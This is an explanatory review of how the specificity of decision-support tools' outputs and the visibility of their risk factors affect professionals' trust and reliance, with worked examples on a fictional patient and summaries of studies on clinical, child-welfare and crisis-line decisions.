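# How output specificity and visible risk factors affect professionals' trust in decision-support tools

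## What are these tools, and what does it mean to trust one?

Decision-support tools are computer programs that give a professional information or advice about a case but leave the decision to that person. Most early ones in medicine ran on rules that experts wrote, such as one that triggers an alert when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these with newer systems, which developers build by applying machine learning to past records. Anyone can inspect a written rule, but it is hard to write rules that capture what clinicians know from experience. Machine learning picks up subtler patterns, but it can also copy the errors and biases in the records, and users often cannot follow how it reaches a result.

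Professionals now encounter two kinds of decision-support tool. A predictive tool estimates the chance of one defined outcome for one person or case. A summarising tool turns records or conversations into shorter text. Most summarising tools now use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce language by predicting what comes next.

An invented patient shows the difference. Mrs Doyle is 84 and has come onto a medical ward with a chest infection. Her file runs to 600 pages, and a nurse has ten minutes to decide what precautions she needs. The predictive tool displays this:

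> Chance of a fall within 30 days: 18%. Main factors: fall at home seven weeks ago; sleeping tablet started on Monday; blood pressure drops on standing.

The summarising tool, working from the same file, produces this:

> An 84-year-old woman was admitted with a chest infection and is improving on antibiotics. She has a history of heart failure, type 2 diabetes and arthritis in both knees. She lives alone, with her daughter nearby, and usually walks with a frame. She fell at home earlier this year but had no fracture. She has been sleeping poorly and recently started medication for it. She was confused on the first night but has since settled. Her daughter is worried about the stairs at home.

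The fall and the sleeping tablet appear both beside the prediction and in the summary, but the summary doesn't connect the tablet with falling. The drop in blood pressure appears only beside the prediction, and the stairs only in the summary. The 18% is an answer to one question, whereas the summary could help a pharmacist, a physiotherapist or a hospital social worker, though each of them would have to work out what follows from it.

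The two kinds of tool differ in their output, though they can use the same technology. A language model, for example, is a predictive tool when it is asked to estimate how likely events are. Wilkins and Benett (2025), in *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare*, used ChatGPT this way. They gave it 12 anonymised child welfare referrals from an English local authority and asked it to rate the likelihood of various later events, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

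### Output specificity

Output specificity is how precise an output is about what will happen, by when, how likely it is and what to do about it. A tool can be precise about one of these and vague about the others.

Outputs differ in how specifically they describe the predicted outcome. "A fall" is narrower than "deterioration", and "a fall that breaks a bone" is narrower still. A user who sees only a label such as "high risk" can't tell which outcome it refers to unless they already know what the developers trained the tool to predict.

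The time horizon matters just as much, because a percentage without one has no fixed meaning. If Mrs Doyle's risk stayed constant, an 18% chance of a fall in each 30 days would compound to about 91% over a year, while an 18% chance over a year would mean a chance of under 2% in the next 30 days. Wilkins and Benett fixed the horizon by asking whether the authority would convene a strategy meeting within 12 weeks and whether the child would come into care within six months.

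Scales also differ in how many steps they have. Theirs had 101, while a hospital warning system called CONCERN has three. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) describe how CONCERN shows a coloured circle beside each patient's name, green for low risk of deterioration, yellow for increased risk and red for high risk. Two patients with quite different risks can therefore have the same colour.

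The last element is a recommended action, which Mrs Doyle's prediction lacks. Adding "review the sleeping tablet" would make the output more specific, but it would also add a judgement about treatment that the 18% alone does not contain. The 17 clinicians whom Schwartz and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether they wanted a tool to make such recommendations.

A precise output can still be wrong, but precision makes the error measurable. Among many patients with a predicted chance of 18%, about 18 in every 100 should fall, and if 40 do, the tool greatly underestimates the risk. For single forecasts, Wilkins and Benett used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and what happened, adds the squares up over the possible outcomes and averages across events. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If Mrs Doyle does not fall, the forecast of 18% scores 0.18² +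 0.18², or about 0.06. If she does fall, it scores 0.82² + 0.82², or about 1.34. On this measure ChatGPT averaged 0.42 and a sample of 581 social workers averaged 0.49, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model was version 3.5, long since superseded, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that probability forecasts can be scored, which isn't possible for a risk factor such as "had a fall at home earlier this year" because it doesn't state a probability.

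### Factor visibility

Factor visibility is how far the user can see which facts about the case produced the output. It comes in roughly four levels.

At the lowest level, the user sees only the output, such as the score that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives to staff who screen child welfare calls in Pennsylvania. The next level is a global explanation, which describes how the tool works in general, such as a list of its inputs. From such a list the nurse would learn that the falls tool takes medication into account, but not whether medication mattered for Mrs Doyle. The third level is a local explanation, which lists the factors behind the output for a particular case, sometimes with a SHAP value, a number for how much each factor raised or lowered the prediction. At the highest level, the tool links to the source record, so the nurse can click on "fall at home seven weeks ago"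 and read the ambulance crew's note.

Real displays often mix the levels. A clinician who clicks on the CONCERN circle sees five categories of input, the weight of each in that patient's prediction, the patient's documentation behind them, and a link to an account of how researchers developed the system. The categories include how often nurses take vital signs and write notes, because nurses document differently when a patient worries them. So a doctor who opens the display to find out what is wrong with the patient may learn mainly that the nurses are concerned. That is useful, but it isn't a symptom, and a display that shows its factors clearly can still leave the user to work out what kind of evidence each one is.

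For a summary, visibility mostly means source links, which connect a statement to the place in the record it came from. A nurse can use a link to check a statement in the summary, but not to find out why the summary leaves out a drop in blood pressure.

Specificity and visibility vary independently, and all four combinations exist:

| | Basis visible | Basis hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Specific output** | A points score added up by hand | A bare risk score |
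| **General output** | A summary with source links | A summary without source links |

A points score could be a printed card that gives two points for a fall in the past year, one for a sedative, and one for low blood pressure on standing, with a table that turns the total into a chance of falling within 30 days. A nurse who adds up four points knows exactly where they came from. Software could produce the same percentage from hundreds of inputs without showing any of them, and its output would be just as specific. If Mrs Doyle's summary in the bottom row included links, the nurse could check it, but it would be no more definite about whether Mrs Doyle will fall.

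A risk score that lists its factors differs from a summary without links in two ways: it gives a definite answer, and it shows its reasons. If professionals prefer the score when the two are compared, either difference could explain the preference.

### What trust consists of

In 2000, Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor published their human-computer trust framework, a widely used account of trust in such tools. Schwartz and colleagues, who based their interviews on it, quote its definition of trust as the extent to which a user is both confident in an intelligent decision aid's advice and "willing to act on the basis of" it.

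The framework divides trust into a part based on the user's intellectual judgement of the system and a part based on feeling. Two concepts on the intellectual side are directly relevant to specificity and visibility. Perceived understandability is the user's sense that they can form a mental picture of the system and predict how it will behave. Perceived technical competence is the user's impression that the system performs its task accurately, given the information it receives. Both are perceptions, so a nurse who feels sure of understanding a tool will trust it more even if that feeling is mistaken.

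Madsen and Gregor turned the framework into a questionnaire, which *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) prints in full. The questionnaire has 25 statements, five each on perceived reliability, technical competence, understandability, faith and personal attachment. For example, "The system correctly uses the information I enter" is listed under technical competence, and "It is easy to follow what the system does" under understandability.

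Understandability and factor visibility overlap only loosely. One understandability item covers whether users know how to use the system for decisions, even if they don't know exactly how it works. A bare risk score with clear instructions could rate well on that item. The competence items are just as indirect, since few users can check a tool's accuracy themselves. In interviews by Schwartz and colleagues, clinicians tended to judge CONCERN accurate when it agreed with their own impression of the patient. This is a reasonable shortcut, but it favors tools that confirm what users already think.

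*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out that the scale can be read as a test of the user's mental model of the system as much as of trust. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the instrument, reports that the emotional components are the strongest indicators of trust and that nobody had yet reported a full validation. A higher trust score is also not always better. The faith items include "When I am uncertain about a decision I believe the system rather than myself," and a hospital that wanted alert nurses would not want them all to agree strongly with that.

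Language models also fit poorly with one reliability item, which covers whether the system responds the same way under the same conditions at different times. A language model draws its words from a probability distribution, so a second run on Mrs Doyle's file may well give a different paragraph. When Swoopes and colleagues showed 19 people ten answers to the same question instead of one, they found no statistically significant change in the ratings. In interviews, some participants treated agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability, while one took the variety as evidence that the system was knowledgeable.

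### Trust is not reliance

Trust is something people report, while reliance is how far their decisions actually follow the tool. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, stress that people can rely on a tool they don't trust or trust a tool without relying on it. A nurse may distrust a falls score but follow it because ward policy requires it, while a colleague who thinks highly of the same score may be too busy to open it.

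Measurements support this, though the samples are small. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners followed a diagnostic aid more than novices did, yet the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Researchers on automation often distinguish compliance, which is acting on an aid's alarms, from reliance in a narrow sense, which is assuming nothing is wrong when the aid gives no alarm. Trust ratings correlated with compliance only among the novices, and with reliance in neither group. The analysis included only 12 certified screeners, so it could easily have missed a modest correlation. The *ROECSG report*, a survey of 80 people in radiation oncology, found something similar in everyday work. Respondents who already used AI reported no more trust in it than those who did not, although they did report that it saved more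 time.

A questionnaire about trust is therefore weak evidence of what people will do. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the tool's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

One cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to trust a suggestion too much because it comes from an automated system. *Using algorithmic decision tools in children's social care* (2019), a Supporting Families blog post by Thea Snow of the innovation foundation Nesta, gives an invented example. A social worker takes a call about a child who has had bruises on her arms and legs for three weeks. The tool rates the child as low risk, and the social worker has misgivings but defers to the rating and closes the case. Snow also describes the opposite habit, algorithmic aversion,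 in which the social worker ignores the tool and trusts 15 years of experience. In both cases the social worker does not weigh the tool's advice against the facts of the call.

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to look at cases where the person and the tool initially disagree, not just count correct decisions. If the nurse and the tool both correctly thought from the start that Mrs Doyle needed precautions, the nurse's correct final decision doesn't show how the nurse treats advice. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures based on disagreements. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the tool's answer when they were wrong at first and the tool was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right at first and the tool was wrong.

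An invented example shows why both rates are needed. A nurse decided which patients needed precautions, and an expert panel later determined which ones did. In 20 cases the nurse was wrong at first and the tool was right, and the nurse switched in 16, a rate of 0.8. In 10 cases the nurse was right at first and the tool was wrong, and the nurse kept the original decision in only 3, a rate of 0.3. Switching corrected 16 decisions and made 7 wrong, so overall accuracy rose even though the nurse accepted most of the tool's mistakes.

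Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 studied novices, often crowd workers recruited online, and 7 used a simulated AI system. Their findings may not apply to experienced social workers.

### Weight of advice

Those measures suit yes-or-no decisions. For numerical estimates, researchers commonly use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the tool's estimate that a person moves after seeing it:

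weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's chance of falling at 30%, sees that the tool puts it at 60%, and settles on 45%. The weight of advice is (45 − 30) ÷ (60 − 30), or 0.5. It would be 0 if the nurse stayed at 30% and 1 if the nurse moved to 60%. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the divisor is zero, and it is hard to interpret when someone moves away from the advice or overshoots it.

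*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used this measure to study advice from people. Thirty students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, saw another student's estimate for each and then answered again, with a small payment for accuracy. The average weight was 0.27, meaning they moved about a quarter of the way toward the other student's estimate, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5. Moving further would often have made their answers more accurate. In Yaniv's sample question, someone dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, within two years of the midpoint.

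Yaniv's explanation for why people discount advice is that they can recall the reasons for their own estimate but can't see the adviser's, so their own view seems better supported. If that is right, showing the factors behind a prediction should lead people to give it more weight. Yaniv also found that people who knew more about the subject discounted advice more, which is a reason to expect professionals to adjust their estimates less than students or crowd workers would.

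The average weight that people give to advice can hide differences between them that would matter to a hospital. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a choice between ignoring the advice, adopting it outright and settling somewhere in between. If ten nurses give a tool's advice an average weight of 0.3, each might have moved 30% of the way toward it, or three might have copied it while seven ignored it.

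The more serious gap is that the formula doesn't account for whether the advice was accurate. Suppose the 60% was wrong because a clerk had filed another patient's falls in this patient's record. A weight of 0.5 then means that the nurse moved 15 percentage points in the wrong direction. If the 60% was sound, the same weight means that the nurse stopped 15 points short. A high weight is good only when the advice is good, so a study that reports only the weight measures reliance but doesn't show whether it was appropriate.

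The formula also requires a first estimate, so in most experiments participants make a decision before they see the tool. On a ward, a nurse may see the score as soon as they open the chart, before making any estimate. The formula is even harder to apply to a summary, which contains no number to move towards. A nurse who reads the summary instead of the 600 pages also has no independent first estimate, because any estimate would be based on facts from the summary. Raees and Papangelis add that generated text often has no single right answer to check a decision against, and that researchers have barely begun to develop measures for it.

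## How specific should a tool's output be?

A narrow estimate tells the user more than a wide one, but it is more likely to be wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, had people rank estimates by preference, and the rankings fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness each add to an estimate's appeal. In one study, participants were told that the United Nations had 159 member countries in 1987 and compared two estimates of that number, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Ninety per cent preferred 140 to 150, although only the wider range contained the right answer.

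To measure the trade-off, Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, divide the error by the precision that the estimate implied:

normalised error = (true value − midpoint of the range) ÷ width of the range

If the result lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the range contained the true value.

Suppose two tools estimate how many of 100 patients like Mrs Doyle will fall within 30 days. One gives a range of 17 to 19 and the other 8 to 28, so both have a midpoint of 18. If 24 patients fall, the normalised error is 6 ÷ 2, or 3, for the narrow range and 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3, for the wide one. The wide range is therefore ten times as accurate on this measure.

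The wide range isn't necessarily more useful. If the ward takes precautions whenever the risk is above 15%, the narrow range leads the nurse to the right decision even though it doesn't include the true figure. The wide range extends to both sides of 15%, so the nurse still doesn't know what to do. If the ward's threshold is 20%, however, the narrow range leads the nurse to withhold precautions that these patients needed, while the wide range correctly shows that the data aren't enough to decide. How precise a tool needs to be therefore depends on how close its estimate is to the threshold for the decision.

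The precision of people's estimates can indicate how accurate they are. Yaniv and Foster gave 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people each, and the wider a person's range, the larger the error tended to be, with average correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. But the ranges were much too narrow. Participants who tried to give ranges they were 95% sure of captured the right answer only 43% of the time, and the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95%.

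Software can print "18%" for a patient with 600 pages of records and for one with a single page, and the two figures look equally reliable. A developer can add a range to show the difference in certainty, but Yaniv and Foster's results suggest that users may like the display less for it. *Perceived accuracy of prediction intervals* (2018) raises the possibility that a wide range seems less informative when a forecaster issues it but looks like a better forecast in retrospect. A nurse in the middle of a shift and a panel reviewing a fall a month later could therefore judge the same display differently.

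### What each form leaves to the professional

The width of a range is only one aspect of specificity. Tools also differ in how much of the decision they leave open:

| Form | Example for Mrs Doyle | What the nurse still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 18% chance of a fall within 30 days | Whether 18% is high enough to act on, and what to do |
| Frequency | Of 100 patients like her, 18 will fall within 30 days | Whether 18 in 100 is high enough to act on, and what to do |
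| Category | Medium risk of a fall | Whether medium risk calls for action, and what to do |
| Flag | A falls symbol beside her name | What to do about it |
| Ranked options | 1. Stop the sleeping tablet. 2. Fit a bed alarm. 3. Refer to physiotherapy. | Which option to choose, if any |
| Single recommendation | Stop the sleeping tablet | Whether to agree |

A nurse who sees a percentage decides what counts as a high risk, but when the tool shows a category or a flag, the developers have already made that decision, and the nurse may not know what threshold they chose. A nurse may also take the absence of a flag beside a patient's name to mean that the patient is safe.

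A recommendation depends on how much the outcomes matter as well as how likely they are. Suppose that precautions take two hours of nursing time per patient and prevent half of all falls, and that a ward considers preventing one fall to be worth 20 hours of nursing time. For a patient whose chance of falling is p, precautions are worth p × 0.5 × 20, or 10p hours. That exceeds the two hours they take only if p is above 20%, so a tool set up for this ward would not recommend precautions for Mrs Doyle, whose risk is 18%. On a ward that values a prevented fall at 40 hours, the threshold is 10%, and the tool would recommend precautions for her at the same risk. A nurse who sees only the recommendation can't tell whether it reflects the patient's condition or somebody's view of how bad a fall is.

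### Lessons from violence risk assessment

Forensic psychologists and psychiatrists had to choose how specifically to describe risk long before machine learning reached their field. Their reports help courts and hospitals decide whether a patient is safe to release, so the wording can affect the patient's liberty and other people's safety.

Heilbrun, Philipson and colleagues surveyed 55 practising clinicians for *Risk communication* (1999). Only one reported giving numerical probabilities, and the clinicians cited nine reasons for not doing so. For *Expert Approaches to Communicating Violence Risk* (2000), Heilbrun, O'Neill and colleagues asked 71 experts, almost all of them psychologists or psychiatrists, to rate six forms of message for each of eight invented cases. The cases varied in whether the person's risk was high or low, whether the purpose was to predict violence or to manage it,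 and whether the main risk factors were fixed, like a past offence, or changeable, like drinking. The experts gave the highest ratings to messages that identified the person's risk factors and specified interventions to reduce the risk.

Such a message is specific about what to do but not necessarily about how likely violence is. It also shows the risk factors, so we can't tell from its popularity whether the experts valued the factors, the advice or the combination. The ratings also measure only how valuable a message seemed, not what anyone decided after reading one.

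For *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent case summaries of psychiatric inpatients to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of discharge. The 409 who replied gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had finer divisions among the small values. Instruction in making such judgements did not remove the effect. *Probability, Danger, and Coercion* found the same dependence on the answer scale, replicated it with forensic clinicians, and interprets it as a sign that people had no consistent quantitative probability in mind. If so, a clinician who seems to disagree with a tool by ten percentage points may only be using numbers differently.

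The way a risk was expressed also affected clinicians' decisions. In a study described by Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2003) in *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, clinicians read another expert's assessment of a patient. When told that 20 of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% would have refused to discharge him. When told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing one, 21% would have refused. In follow-up studies, participants who read the percentage pictured one person who was unlikely to hurt anybody, while those who read the frequency pictured violent patients. The researchers concluded that these frightening images made the same risk feel greater.

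So a developer who changes "20%" to "20 out of 100" could roughly double the number of patients whom clinicians want to keep in hospital, without changing the model. The comparison doesn't show which group was right, because how dangerous a patient must be for a hospital to refuse discharge is a matter of values. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because most of the people approached for three surveys of this kind did not answer. *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication, 1996-1998* (Slovic and Monahan, 2013) records response rates between 28% and 46.6%. In *Communicating Violence Risk*, Monahan, Heilbrun and colleagues later surveyed 226 psychologists with an interest in forensic work and found that frequencies led to more cautious decisions only among those who worked in forensic facilities. A hospital can't assume that a format tested on one group of staff will have the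 same effect on another.

### A flag against a recommendation

Percentages and frequencies describe but don't recommend an action. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment that most directly compares a description with a recommendation, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians by emailing staff at hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university mailing lists. Everyone took part online between May and December 2021.

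Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described him as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it described him as Muslim or did not mention religion. Because the same emergency appeared with different identities, any consistent difference in the responses had to come from the identity.

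One group decided without AI. The other four received advice from a language model, GPT-2, and each saw one version of the model and one style of advice. The researchers had biased one version by training it further on 2,000 short sentences, so that it suggested calling the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. The unbiased version suggested this equally often regardless of race or religion. Prescriptive advice named the action, as in "our model thinks you should call for police help". Descriptive advice only flagged a risk of violence, and no flag was equivalent to recommending medical help.

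Adam and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds for two groups, so a value of 1 means no difference. If participants sent the police to 30% of white men, for example, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean that they sent the police to about 40% of Black men in the same situation. These are the odds ratios for calling the police without AI and with each style of biased advice:

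| Comparison | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs Caucasian | 0.84 | **1.54** | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | **1.49** | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs Caucasian | 1.10 | **1.55** | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | **1.72** | 0.83 |

Only the four values in bold differ significantly from 1. Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a significant bias. Biased recommendations introduced a significant bias, and clinical experience did not noticeably protect against it. Biased flags produced no significant disparity, nor did recommendations or flags from the unbiased model.

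People followed flags less than recommendations, whether or not the model was biased. Among clinicians, a recommendation from the biased model to call the police multiplied the odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag from the same model had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87). The unbiased model's recommendations multiplied the odds by 2.74, and its flags by 1.57. Non-experts did not significantly follow flags from either model.

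The experiment shows clearly that flags from the biased model influenced clinicians less than its recommendations did. The 95% confidence intervals for how far clinicians followed the model do not overlap (1.81 to 4.40 for recommendations and 0.57 to 1.33 for flags). The experiment also suggests, less firmly, that flags kept clinicians' decisions fairer, but the intervals for how differently they treated Black and white men overlap widely (1.06 to 2.25 for recommendations and 0.76 to 1.65 for flags).

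The prescriptive groups also received a recommendation on every call, while the descriptive groups saw nothing on calls the model had not flagged. Some of the gap in influence may come from participants overlooking the absence of a flag. But the instructions linked the police to the risk of violence, so participants who believed a flag had an obvious next step. The most striking part of the result is that requiring such a simple inference weakened the model's influence this much.

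The setting was artificial because participants read about the emergencies with no caller waiting, and the summaries stated the men's race outright. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that this might not trigger the biases that a name or an accent would. GPT-2's small size compared with current models matters little here because the researchers built the bias in on purpose. A larger limitation is that the calls had no agreed correct answers, so the experiment measured whether people treated identical cases alike, not whether they sent the right help.

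### Ranked lists and exact doses

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, used expert ratings as the standard of correctness. Five senior psychopharmacologists (specialists in psychiatric drugs) rated 24 antidepressants for each of five invented patients, scoring each drug 0 for a poor choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 1 for the best. Then 220 American clinicians, nearly 90% of them psychiatrists, chose a drug in 17 scenarios. Five scenarios had no AI advice. In the other twelve, the clinicians saw a list of five drugs with one highlighted as the top recommendation. The list gave each drug a stability score (the predicted chance that the patient would stay on it for at least three months) and a score for the risk of dropping out of treatment. The researchers made up the AI's output so that the top recommendation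 was right in eight scenarios and wrong in four.

The clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with incorrect advice. Only the drop with incorrect advice was statistically significant. There were twice as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones, so the gains and losses cancelled out, and the overall average with advice was 0.356. If the clinicians had taken the top recommendation every time, they would have scored 0.667.

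A ranked list is supposed to leave room for judgement. When the researchers made the top recommendation wrong, they changed only that item, so clinicians could choose from other drugs that the experts considered reasonable, but the wrong recommendation still did harm. Every clinician who saw advice saw both the list and the highlighted drug, so the experiment can't show whether the list reduced the harm or whether an unranked list would have avoided it.

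The twelve scenarios also varied in whether the advice came with reasons. Clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with four details from the patient's history, presented as the reasons for it. This was significantly lower than their score without advice, but not significantly different from their scores when wrong recommendations came with other explanations or none. They were about equally confident in their decisions whether the advice was right, wrong or absent. Clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it, even though clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the tool as more useful.

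Treatment decisions often have several parts, so professionals can do more than accept or reject the advice. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, studied this with advice on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatments for sepsis include intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers rebuilt a well-known model called the AI Clinician, which assigns a patient to one of 750 states and picks the best of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses for the next four hours.

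Twenty-four intensive care clinicians thought aloud as they treated four patients from real hospital records. They treated one without AI, one with a recommendation in text, one with the text and a chart of the factors behind the patient's classification, and one with the text and a chart ranking five possible treatments. The researchers chose moments when the model's advice differed from what most clinicians had historically done, so that it would challenge the participants' judgement.

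The clinicians rated the recommendation 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the factor chart than when it was text alone, but their decisions hardly differed. They chose the same treatment as the model about 42% of the time in all three AI conditions, compared with 33% when they hadn't seen its advice. With only 24 decisions in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Everyone also saw the displays in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of the display from that of practice.

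In the recordings, seven clinicians were never visibly influenced by the advice, three either took all of it or none of it, and two accepted at least part of it every time. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating. In 14 of their 36 decisions with AI, for example, they agreed with the advice about fluids or about vasopressors but not both. Some accepted the treatment but changed the dose, or gave the fluids immediately and waited to see whether the patient needed the vasopressor.

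An exact dose could help. One experienced doctor said that when the AI's recommendation matched the general plan, a specific amount of fluid left one fewer decision to make. But the exactness also exposed the model's weaknesses. Its doses came from a fixed set of levels, based on how often clinicians in the training records had given each amount, and most were very small for resuscitating a patient. One participant compared a recommended 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". The four-hour step was also too long for unstable patients, whom several clinicians would have wanted to reassess within an hour or two. A recommendation of just "more fluids" from the same model would have drawn neither complaint.

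When clinicians negotiate, accepting only parts of the model's advice, nobody knows whether they keep the good parts and discard the bad. The model rated each combination of doses as a whole, so a clinician who accepts its fluid dose but rejects its vasopressor dose ends up with a treatment that the model did not recommend and that the clinician would not have chosen alone. Such a compromise is hard to check because sepsis treatment rarely has a single right answer.

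### Recommend or describe?

The main argument for recommending an action is that professionals can use the recommendation immediately. On a busy ward, a risk estimate that doesn't suggest what to do may change nothing. Sivaraman and colleagues observe that early warning systems for sepsis have generally not altered treatment or patients' outcomes, and they suggest that such systems fall short when they don't give clinicians information that is both new and actionable. The experts whom Heilbrun and colleagues surveyed in 2000 also preferred messages that specified interventions, although the nurses and doctors who used CONCERN were split on the question.

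The case for stopping at a description is that it leaves professionals freer to disagree. Whether that is an advantage depends on how often they would be right to. Consider only yes-or-no cases in which the professional and the tool disagree at first, so that one of them must be wrong. Let q be the share of these cases in which the tool is right, and s the share in which the professional switches to the tool's answer. If people switch equally often whether the tool is right or wrong, the net gain in correct decisions is:

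gain per disagreement = s × q − s × (1 − q) = s × (2q − 1)

Suppose professionals switch in 60% of disagreements when the tool recommends an action and in 30% when it only describes the risk. If the tool is right in 70% of disagreements, recommendations add a net 24 correct decisions per 100 disagreements, and descriptions add 12. If the tool is right in 40%, recommendations lose a net 12 and descriptions lose 6. On this reasoning, the better a tool is relative to its users, the more correct decisions they miss when it only describes the risk. The psychiatrists in the study by Jacobs and colleagues scored well below the simulated tool, so following it more often would have helped them on average.

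The calculation changes if a description makes people more selective. Suppose that, with a description, they switch in 40% of the cases where the tool is right and only 10% of those where it is wrong. At 70% accuracy the net gain is then 28 − 3, or 25 per 100, slightly better than with recommendations. The clinicians in the hotline experiment were somewhat selective in this way, following flags from the unbiased model but not from the biased one. Adam and colleagues aren't certain why, but suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might have followed a model with a subtler bias. The non-experts followed neither model's flags, so the description reduced the tool's influence on them without making them more selective.

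Average accuracy can also hide errors concentrated in one group. A model could be right in 70% of disagreements overall but wrong in most of those involving Black men. Its recommendations would then improve decisions overall but worsen decisions about that group. An organisation that has checked its tool's accuracy only in aggregate has more reason to prefer descriptions than one that has checked it for each group it serves.

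Eleven of the 24 intensive care clinicians mentioned wanting more information from the bedside, for example from an ultrasound or from raising the patient's legs to see how the circulation responds. One said this would be better evidence than anything the algorithm had. This suggests that a tool could advise professionals on what to check next, which falls between describing the patient and recommending a treatment. For Mrs Doyle, "measure her blood pressure lying down and standing up" is as quick to act on as "stop the sleeping tablet". The check takes a few minutes, does no harm if the prediction is wrong, and gives the nurse a fact that may not be in the record. A child protection tool could similarly suggest calling the child's school before anyone decides whether to open an investigation. Adam, Jacobs and Sivaraman and their colleagues all tested advice about the decision itself, so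 their results can't show whether professionals would handle advice about what to check any better.

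## Does seeing the risk factors make professionals trust a prediction more?

Professionals tend to say it does. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, an October 2026 survey in acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, though only 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. However, people are not always right about what changes their minds, and developers' different ways of showing the factors behind a prediction give users quite different information.

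### Four ways to show the factors

A points score, such as the printed falls card, needs no further explanation, because the factors add up to the prediction. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) argue in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* that developers should prefer readable models where they can, because the explanation then matches what the model does.

A more complex model needs a separate program to explain each prediction after it is made. The most common method in healthcare is SHAP, which starts from a baseline patient, adds the real patient's factors one at a time and records how much each one changes the prediction. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

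A model that predicts falls might use only two factors, a recent fall (A) and taking a sleeping tablet (B). It might predict a risk of 10% for a patient with neither, 20% with A alone, 14% with B alone and 30% with both.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| B first, then A | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 13 | 7 |

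The two SHAP values add up to 20, which is exactly the gap between the baseline of 10% and the patient's 30%. The general formula comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members:

SHAP value of factor i = sum over all S of [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ f(S plus i) − f(S) ]

Here M is the number of factors, S is any set of factors without i (including the empty set), and |S| is the number of factors in S. The term f(S) is the prediction for a patient who has the factors in S and baseline values for everything else. An exclamation mark means multiplying a number by every smaller whole number down to 1, so 3! is 6, and 0! is defined as 1. The first bracket is the share of orders in which the factors in S, and no others, come before i. The formula gives ½ × (20 − 10) + ½ × (30 − 14) = 13 for A and ½ × (14 − 10) + ½ × (30 −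 20) = 7 for B.

Without the sleeping tablet, the patient's predicted risk would drop by 10 points, from 30% to 20%, but a nurse could easily mistake the 7 for that drop. The SHAP value is lower because it averages the 10 with the 4 points the tablet adds for a patient who hasn't fallen recently.

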